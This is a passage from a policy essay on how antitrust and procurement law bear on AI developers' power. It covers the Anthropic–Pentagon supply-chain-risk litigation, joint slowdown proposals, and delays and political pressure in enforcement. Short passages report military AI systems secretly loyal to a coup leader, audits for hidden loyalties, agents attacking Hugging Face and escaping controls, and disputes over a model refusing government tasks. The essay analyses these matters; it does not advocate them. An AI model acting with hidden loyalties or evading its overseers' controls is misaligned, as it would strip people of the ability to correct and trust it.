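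The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

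In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. The law covers "any person", not just an adversary, who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority concluded that no hostile motive was necessary. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it believed the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

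The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the conflict, because the judges also disagreed about the government's motive and how far to trust its account of the risk. Some of the evidence looks weaker as described in Lin's judgment, which says the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the overseas operation.

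Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop deliberate subversion by deception. Under the majority's reading, a contractor could count as a security risk for openly enforcing limits in its contract. CCIA, a technology industry association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

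The D.C. Circuit ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The ruling doesn't restore Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, which Lin found unlawful.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases. Congress could also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill in July contained a clause that would stop officials from designating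 an American company for declining contract terms.

### Limits that utility law places on regulators

Utility law has long dealt with officials who might favour one company. A regulator usually has to hear objections before it acts, give reasons based on evidence and defend them in court if someone appeals. A published tariff applies to every customer in the same position. FERC can't change a filed electricity rate retroactively, even when the change would seem fair. An official who wants to punish one company therefore has to change a public rule for others as well, or give a reason that a judge can examine.

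Congress could apply these limits to AI. An agency that allocated scarce chips could publish its criteria and a record of who received what. If models needed an agency's approval, the law could require the agency to approve any model that met the published conditions and to explain each refusal within a fixed time.

Those limits would restrain the government less when it is a customer. A tariff governs how a regulator treats the companies it oversees, but it doesn't determine whether a president may use AI to monitor journalists. Exceptions for national security can also weaken procedural rights. The law in the D.C. Circuit case normally requires officials to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but lets them exclude it first if they find an urgent need.

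Common carriage could make the danger worse. A telephone company can't refuse service to a customer because it dislikes the customer's opinions. If Congress imposed the same duty on AI developers without exceptions, Anthropic would have to let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose.

### Checks on how governments use AI

Forethought proposes measures that deal directly with a leader's control of AI systems. Each depends on someone outside that leader's control.

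| Check | How it would limit a leader | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent suppliers | No single company provides all the AI in the armed forces | One company's systems may be enough for a coup |
| Rules on lawful use | AI systems refuse illegal orders, and no one person directs too many military systems | The leader appoints the officials who decide what is lawful |
| Audits | Outside experts search models, training data and code for hidden loyalties | The developer's technology may be too advanced for the auditors |
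| Legislative oversight | Legislators with their own technical staff investigate and can cut funding | The leader's party may control the legislature |

Buying military AI from several suppliers offers only limited protection against a coup. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if a tenth of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the coup's leader and the rest did nothing. If ten companies each supplied a tenth of an automated army, one compromised supplier would be enough. Governments could train the other systems to defend the constitution, but those systems would then have to judge which side was breaking the law, and a mistake could start a war.

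Rules on lawful use are the closest substitute for a soldier's refusal, because they can take effect when someone gives the order. A contract is weaker, as Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits on the Pentagon or see how the Pentagon used Claude. A restriction trained into the model would still work after delivery. But the D.C. Circuit majority counted such restrictions as evidence of a security risk, so a developer that trains a model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considers lawful may lose its military business.

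### Can competition between suppliers preserve the power to refuse?

Antitrust law can help keep several suppliers in business. In 2022 the Pentagon reported that mergers had reduced the number of its main aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. That year the FTC sued to stop one of the five, Lockheed Martin, from buying the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, and Lockheed dropped the deal. Enforcers could use the same law against mergers between companies that supply military AI.

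A company with many other customers can afford to lose a government contract, so it can more easily refuse an illegal order. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because most of its revenue came from businesses. Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic threatened that revenue, since many large companies also work for the military. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If courts limited officials to that response, a company that refused would lose one customer instead of most of its business.

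The government can reply by finding a more willing supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. A larger number of suppliers can even make an illegal order easier to carry out. Suppose each of *n* companies would refuse the order with probability *r*, whatever the others did. If one company could do the whole job, the chance of finding at least one that would agree is:

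1 − rⁿ

If each company has an 80 percent chance of refusing (*r* = 0.8), a government with one supplier has a 20 percent chance of success, and a government with four has a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴). If the job needed all four companies to cooperate, the chance would fall to 0.16 percent (0.2⁴). In practice the companies' decisions would be linked, because a company that saw officials punish the first refusal might comply.

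Competition therefore protects a company's ability to refuse only when the government can't easily give all the work to a company that agrees. Contracts that make it easy to change suppliers reduce a company's power over the government, but they also make its refusal easier to get around. For the most dangerous uses, a legislature could require more than one party's consent. For example, it could bar AI systems from using force inside the country until a second supplier's system and a judge had both approved the order.

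## Agreements among AI developers

Having several AI suppliers protects governments and other customers only if the suppliers decide separately. If the leading developers agreed on when to release new models, who could use them, or what tests a model must pass, they could together hold power that none has alone.

American antitrust law is much stricter about agreements among developers than about one developer's growth. At the shares Besanson reports, no developer is close to the monopoly power that section 2 of the Sherman Act requires. Section 1 requires only an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 77 percent of the business API market, so an agreement among the three would affect most customers.

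### How rivals can hold power jointly

Rivals can jointly control something that others need. By 1912 a group of railways had bought the bridges and ferry that carried trains across the Mississippi at St Louis. The Supreme Court found that their combination violated the Sherman Act and required them to admit other railways on reasonable terms. A single company that had built its own bridge would have had a much weaker duty to share it.

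Competitors can also agree on how fast to improve their products. In 1969 American carmakers settled a Justice Department suit that accused them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.

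AI developers who slowed down to make their models safer would have a better motive than the carmakers did, but their incentives would resemble those of a cartel's members. Suppose two developers each gain 2 if both race ahead and 3 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it gains nothing and the other gains 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 2. They can each gain 3 only with an enforceable agreement. The same payoffs could apply to two companies deciding whether to keep their prices high.

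Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a pause needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, and that these are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

### Why public safety is not a defence

Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output as illegal per se, which means they condemn them almost automatically. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps it.

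Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to agreements they would ordinarily condemn outright, such as limits on output. The Supreme Court did this in a 1984 case about limits on televised college football because a sports league can't exist without some joint rules, but it still struck down the limits. AI developers can sell models without agreeing on how fast to develop them, so this exception would not help them much. However, judges also hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, and an AI safety pause would be new to them.

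Even under the rule of reason, the companies could not argue that competition itself is dangerous. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society barred its members from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and a court could not reconsider that decision for one industry. The Court added that an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

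The ruling makes sense as a limit on who can exempt an industry from competition. Cars, medicines and bridges can all kill people, and if their makers could suspend competition whenever they thought it unsafe, many industries could run lawful cartels. The Court left Congress free to grant exemptions.

It also left room for rules that help competition work. Developers could argue, for example, that a shared safety test helps customers compare models. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because AI's worst risks fall on people who never bought the product. But a developer's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

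### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

By late June 2026 Anthropic had said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers study current models and make later ones safer.

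The plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A company that takes the first step alone faces little antitrust risk. The second step is an agreement between competitors, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it would need government support.

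Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but thought OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption.

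### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

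The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, although Eastman (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* that they trace its beginnings to several months earlier. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. The *Noerr* doctrine would protect those requests, but not a private agreement to slow down while the companies waited for an answer.

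The plaintiffs must first show an agreement. In *Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the regional Bell companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company might have stayed in its own territory for its own reasons. The AI subscribers have more evidence, since the rivals responded publicly to a specific proposal. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked each to restrict cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Court inferred an agreement without proof that they had discussed it with one another.

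But those distributors changed their contracts, whereas praising an essay doesn't commit anyone to delaying a model, and Amodei's plan left the limits to later negotiation. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption could help the plaintiffs, but it could also refer to safety work that OpenAI would do alone.

The subscribers would also have to prove harm, which means comparing the models they received with hypothetical ones. As of early December 2026, the case appeared to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling.

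### The request for an exemption

Some senators had already tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (17 September 2026). Gold reported that the debate over AI safety had made the effort more significant. AI developers' lobbying between July and September also touched on antitrust, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

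The Trump administration was hostile to the request for an antitrust exemption. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

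Law360 reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had asked in his essay for a narrower waiver that would cover only conversations. Under that waiver, companies could discuss a slowdown but could still break the law by agreeing to one.

Trump preferred a voluntary deal, and on 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord therefore did little to help the companies slow down.

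In November Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of progress. It also describes steps that Anthropic has taken alone. Both approaches avoid the section 1 problem, because a company that obeys a law or limits itself has not made an agreement with its rivals.

### Would an exemption protect the public or the leaders?

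Some antitrust lawyers think the companies already have enough freedom to coordinate on safety, as Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a group of unnamed antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common view was that Congress should not create an exemption but that agencies should explain what they would allow. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would go on to weigh other social goals too.

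In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead supports a limited exemption but opposes a general one for AI companies. Felstead accepts that most safety cooperation is probably lawful but thinks legal uncertainty discourages it. Felstead favours a draft law that would let companies exchange information about serious risks from frontier models, and would also allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and undergo outside review.

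Other critics distrust the companies that are asking. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

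Whether a slowdown would entrench the leading developers depends on its terms. If every developer stopped improving its models, the current ranking would stay the same. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would let weaker competitors catch up. Requiring expensive tests could hold them back, because a $5 million test adds 0.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model but 50 percent to the cost of a $10 million one.

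### Legal protection short of a new law

Developers could already seek several kinds of protection, and an exemption would add another.

| Form | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Registered research venture or standards body | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Does not cover limits on selling products |
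| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against federal and state antitrust suits | The government must sponsor and supervise it |
| New exemption | Whatever immunity Congress chooses | Congress must pass it, and may draw it too widely |

The Justice Department can issue a business review letter quickly, as it did in April 2020 when it cleared medical suppliers to work with the government on distributing protective equipment during the pandemic. But the department can change its position, and a letter would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

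The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 reduces what private plaintiffs can win. Suppose 10 million subscribers prove that an agreement made their service worth $2 a month less for a year. Their loss is $240 million, and the companies would normally owe three times that, or $720 million. If the companies had properly registered a research venture that the Act covers, they would owe only the $240 million. In 2004, Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them.

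Guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000 presumed that most collaborations were lawful if the participants had no more than 20 percent of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and by June 2026 had opened an inquiry into replacing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would together exceed the old threshold, since their combined share is nearly four times as high.

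Informal government approval does not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to buy up surplus petrol and support its price. The Supreme Court held that this did not make the scheme lawful. The White House accord would not by itself protect the companies that signed it.

The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that a less restrictive agreement would not meet the threat, and government officials attend the meetings. The government used this procedure in 2020 for medical supplies. If it approved an agreement to slow AI development this way, the companies would be safer from lawsuits, but the president would gain influence over how fast each of them could develop its models.

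### Sharing incident reports

An agreement to share reports of dangerous model behaviour would probably survive an antitrust challenge. It limits nobody's output, and a developer that learns how a rival's agents escaped their controls can fix the same weakness in its own systems. The leading developers already share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

The main danger is that the reports reveal commercially sensitive information. A report on a failed test might disclose when a rival plans to release its next model, and companies that know one another's plans can delay their own releases without making an explicit agreement. An independent organisation could remove dates, prices and customer names before passing the reports on. It should also admit smaller developers, because newcomers' products could be less safe if the leading developers kept safety information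 to themselves.

A temporary 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats, and it could cover some AI incidents while it remains in force. Felstead favours an exemption modelled on this one.

### A common test before release

Developers could also agree to run the same safety test on every new model. If they publish the results and each decides alone how to respond, a court would almost certainly judge the agreement under the rule of reason and would probably uphold it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025.

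An agreement not to release a model that fails a test is riskier under antitrust law. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that utilities refused to supply gas for its product because a trade association had not approved it, and that its competitors influenced the association's tests. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. An AI test would be easier to defend if independent experts wrote the criteria, any developer could take the test at a reasonable price, and a company that failed could appeal.

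The companies would also need to defend their agreement as good for competition. They could argue that customers buy more AI when they can trust it, but *Professional Engineers* rules out the argument that competition would otherwise make AI unsafe.

### A cap on training compute

An agreement to limit the computing power used to train each model would probably not survive an antitrust challenge. It restricts what competitors produce, so a court might condemn it without considering its purpose. If the court used the rule of reason instead, *Professional Engineers* would rule out the companies' best reason for the cap.

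A cap would also save the companies money. If costs keep rising at the rate Forethought cited, a developer that spends $900 million on a frontier model this year would need $2.25 billion for next year's. A cap at this year's level would save that developer $1.35 billion, but its subscribers would wait longer for a better model. The companies could sincerely want more time for safety research and still profit from the delay, and a court would have trouble telling the two motives apart.

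On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Legally, that is still an agreement to hold back a product, so changing what the cap measures would not solve the problem.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have suggested a less direct arrangement, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If one company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the auditor tells the others to pause work on similar models. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a single contract between rivals, especially if the auditor has no discretion. But a court could still infer an agreement among the developers, as one did with the film distributors, because each would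 sign expecting the others to do the same.

A legal limit on computing, like one the SAFE AI Act might allow, would avoid this difficulty in the United States. An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes accepted restrictions that serve a public purpose, including a Dutch ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants. In 2023, however, it said this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. The European Commission has put the carmakers' diesel agreement in that category.

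## Speed and independence of enforcement

A law can cover an AI company's conduct and still do little to limit its power, because a case may take too long or officials may decide not to bring one. American monopoly cases usually take years to produce an enforceable order. A 2026 Supreme Court ruling also gave the president more control over who brings them.

### From complaint to final appeal

The table gives the main dates in five large federal monopoly cases.

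| Case | Filed | Liability | Remedy | Final appeal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | No ruling; settled during the trial | Settled January 1982, approved that August | February 1983 | Break-up in January 1984 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | November 2002 | June 2004 | Rules on conduct |
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 | Pending | Data sharing and limits on contracts |
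| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025 | September 2026 | Pending | Rules on conduct |
| Meta | December 2020 | Meta won, November 2025 | None | Pending | None so far |

In the Microsoft case, the first judge ordered a break-up in June 2000, but an appeals court overturned that order a year later. The Justice Department then settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct, and Massachusetts kept seeking stronger ones until 2004.

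The advertising case was the fastest of the three recent cases and was heard in a Virginia court known for its speed, but it still took 43 months to reach a remedy. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell its advertising exchange and the software that publishers use to manage their advertising space. Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order any sale. Her ruling came a year after the trial on remedies ended (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). During closing arguments, she had worried that a break-up could not take effect while Google appealed, whereas rules on conduct could start sooner. Slow appeals can therefore lead to weaker remedies as well as later ones.

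The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief" because Google must make its products work closely with its rivals' products. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expects Google's dominance to continue. Publishers are also suing Google in New York and have asked the judge there not to postpone their trial while Google appeals the Virginia ruling (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

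Federal enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

The passage of time hurt the FTC's case against Meta in another way. The agency wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta had bought in 2012 and 2014. The judge held that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist at the time of the judgment, and found that by then Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube. The case may have come too late, or competition may have made it unnecessary. The FTC was still trying to revive the case in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

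### How much the AI industry could grow during a case

Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate throughout a six-year case, or 72 months, they would multiply by:

2^(72/9) = 2⁸ = 256

This extends a recent trend and is not a forecast. Growth has slowed since 2023, and shortages of electricity, memory chips or money could slow it further.

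On the same assumption, the final year of the case would account for about 60 percent of all the computing power sold during it, and the first year for less than 1 percent. Evidence about who controlled computing power when the government sued would therefore cover a tiny part of what existed when the judge ruled. A company with a steady share of sales would control far more computing power by the end of the case without looking any more dominant.

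### What can happen sooner

Merger reviews and designations of large platforms usually take months rather than years.

| Procedure | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm | Deal announced September 2020 | Abandoned February 2022, after the FTC sued | 17 months |
| EU review of Nvidia and Run:ai | Deal announced April 2024 | Cleared December 2024 | 8 months |
| First DMA gatekeepers | Companies reported their size July 2023 | Designated September 2023 | 2 months, plus 6 to comply |
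| DMA designation of AWS and Azure | November 2025 | December 2026 | 13 months, plus 6 to comply |
| UK designation of Google in search | January 2025 | October 2025 | 9 months, before any conduct rules |

At the growth rate calculated earlier, quarterly chip sales would double during a nine-month British designation. They would grow about fourfold in the 19 months between the opening of the EU's cloud investigations and the deadline for Amazon and Microsoft to comply.

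Delay usually helps a company accused of monopolising, because it can keep doing what the government objects to until it loses. But companies that want to merge generally have to wait, and their financing may expire or their employees may leave in the meantime. Nvidia abandoned its attempt to buy Arm without any court ruling against it.

Courts and some regulators can also issue interim orders, which restrain a company while the main case continues. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. The authority acted five months after opening its investigation and before deciding whether Meta had broken the law.

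American enforcers usually need a judge's approval to stop a company's conduct before a case is decided, and the judge will want evidence of harm that a later ruling could not repair. In December 1997 a judge ordered Microsoft to stop requiring computer makers to take its browser with Windows, but an appeals court cancelled the order six months later. An AI company's rivals would have the best chance of winning such an order after a sudden change, such as losing access to a model they already use, because it would be harder to prove that a gradual decline in service quality was about to cause permanent damage.

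Duties set in advance can also take effect before a lawsuit reaches trial. The European Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, within a week of the FTC's complaint against Meta. By March 2024 legislators had passed the law, the Commission had designated Meta, and Meta had to comply, more than a year before the FTC's trial began in April 2025. But enforcing those duties also takes time. The Commission opened investigations into Apple and Meta in March 2024 and took 13 months to fine them, and both companies challenged the fines in court. The British authorities also spent 21 months studying the cloud market before deciding not to open a designation case.

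A lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before any judgment. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. In June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for software it had included with its computers, which gave independent software companies a better chance to compete. IBM had begun planning the change while the department was investigating. Historians disagree about how much the threat of a lawsuit mattered, because rising software costs gave IBM another reason to make the change.

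The law professor Tim Wu has argued that Microsoft, after years of antitrust scrutiny, held back from using Windows to destroy the young Google. Bill Gates said in 2019 that Microsoft lost the market for phone operating systems because the antitrust case had distracted it. Nobody can check what Microsoft would have done without the case. Google, by contrast, kept paying for exclusive default placement long after the government sued over it. A lawsuit may restrain an AI developer that fears a break-up, but a developer that expects to gain a decisive lead before the judgment has less reason to hold back.

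### The president's power over the FTC

For most of its history the FTC had some formal independence. Five commissioners ran it, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners without citing any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

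The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter in June 2026, holding that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the FTC exercises such power because it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed to more than a century of independent agencies, beginning with the railway regulator that Congress created in 1887.

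The ruling covers only the FTC, but FERC's commissioners have similar protection from dismissal, which the Congressional Research Service now considers legally precarious. If they lose it, a president could threaten to dismiss commissioners who refused to help a favoured company connect its data centres to the grid. The Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which an agency that Congress created to regulate AI would lack.

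The Justice Department never had this kind of independence, so the two federal antitrust agencies now answer to the White House in much the same way. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has defended keeping both. The two agencies can still develop different expertise, but a company that wins over the president may no longer have to persuade a second, more independent enforcer.

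Congress could respond by taking powers away from the agencies, although the president could veto such a law. It could also require a quorum of commissioners, or a supermajority vote that includes someone from the minority party, before an agency can act. Both rules would make it harder for a president to use an agency against an opponent. They would also help companies avoid enforcement by making it easier to stop the agency from acting at all.

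### Political pressure in merger cases

Political interference in antitrust dates back at least to 1971, when President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to drop an appeal against the conglomerate ITT, which had offered money for the Republican convention. Congress responded in 1974 with the Tunney Act, which requires companies to disclose their contacts with officials about an antitrust settlement and requires a judge to decide whether the settlement serves the public interest.

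The most detailed recent evidence comes from a Tunney Act case over Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations, and together with Cisco, the largest, they had more than 70 percent of the market. The Justice Department sued to stop the deal in January 2025.

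That month HPE hired three people with connections to the new administration. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, based on evidence that state attorneys general gathered and the department and HPE did not meaningfully contest. HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software and to invest more than $70 billion in the United States, a promise that would have done nothing for competition in wireless networks. Officials in the Antitrust Division said HPE would have to sell a business that competed in that market.

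Roger Alford, a deputy to division head Gail Slater, testified that Slater objected strongly to including the investment plan. According to Alford, Slater said that one of HPE's lobbyists, Mike Davis, had threatened to destroy her job if she didn't approve the settlement.

HPE then went to the department's leaders, who settled the case in June 2025, less than two weeks before the trial. The division's staff appear to have taken no part in the last two weeks of talks. The settlement required HPE to license the software and sell a smaller business that mainly served small customers. In July, the department fired Alford and another of Slater's deputies.

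Several states asked the court to reject the settlement. In January 2026, Judge Casey Pitts declined to stop HPE and Juniper from combining their operations while he reviewed it, because he had seen no evidence that this would irreparably harm competition (Bloomberg Law, *HPE-Juniper Integration Allowed as Judge Reviews Settlement*, 2026). He approved the settlement in August, two and a half years after the companies announced the deal.

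Pitts wrote that the settlement would hurt competition more than blocking the merger would, but that he had no power to block it. If he had refused to approve the settlement, the department could have dropped its case and left the merger with no conditions. He also thought the government might have lost at trial, partly because the companies' market shares were lower than in earlier successful cases. Staff may have advised against suing in 2024. The lobbying therefore doesn't prove that the department gave up a case it would have won.

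Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that the judge approved the HPE-Juniper settlement despite violations of the disclosure rules, and that legal experts asked whether the Act still works. The Act brought out facts that the Justice Department had not volunteered, but only because the states joined the case. The states can still file their own suit against the merger.

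Slater left on 12 February 2026, less than a year after the Senate had confirmed her by 78 votes to 19. She announced her resignation, but the White House had asked for it, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* (2026). An official said Trump had backed her removal, according to ABA Journal's *Justice Department's head of antitrust resigns amid tensions on enforcement*.

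A month earlier the department had let the property broker Compass buy its largest rival, Anywhere, although Slater and the division's lawyers had recommended an in-depth review. Slater's departure came weeks before a trial in which the government sought to separate the concert company Live Nation from Ticketmaster. Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) describes settlement talks with Live Nation as the latest source of tension between Slater and the department's leaders. Live Nation's shares rose as much as 5.8 percent on news of Slater's departure.

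These cases matter for AI because the same department is reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and investigating its deal with Groq. They contain no evidence of improper pressure in either Nvidia inquiry.

### The case for political control

Stanley Woodward, who now supervises the department's antitrust work and took part in the HPE settlement, has argued that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials (Law360, *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*). Chad Mizelle, the former chief of staff who pushed the settlement through, said after Slater's departure that officials must be willing to advance the president's priorities. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, defends the removal ruling as one that applies to presidents of any party.

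Antitrust officials can reshape whole industries. Voters can remove a president whose appointees let mergers raise prices, but they have no direct way to remove a career lawyer who does the job badly. An independent agency can also pursue a mistaken policy for years, or protect an industry that elected leaders want to open to competition.

But voters can judge only what they know about. In the HPE case, the companies had closed the deal more than six months before voters learned how the department had settled, and voters learned only because states with their own legal powers investigated. A president also answers for hundreds of policies at a single election, so voters are unlikely to punish one favour to one company. Elected leaders who control enforcement are more accountable when they must give their instructions in writing, publish their reasons and disclose who lobbied them.

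Having separate enforcers is another protection. States joined both federal cases against Google and could continue if the Justice Department settled, as some states did after it settled with Microsoft. Private companies can also sue, and foreign authorities don't answer to the American president.

### Regulatory capture

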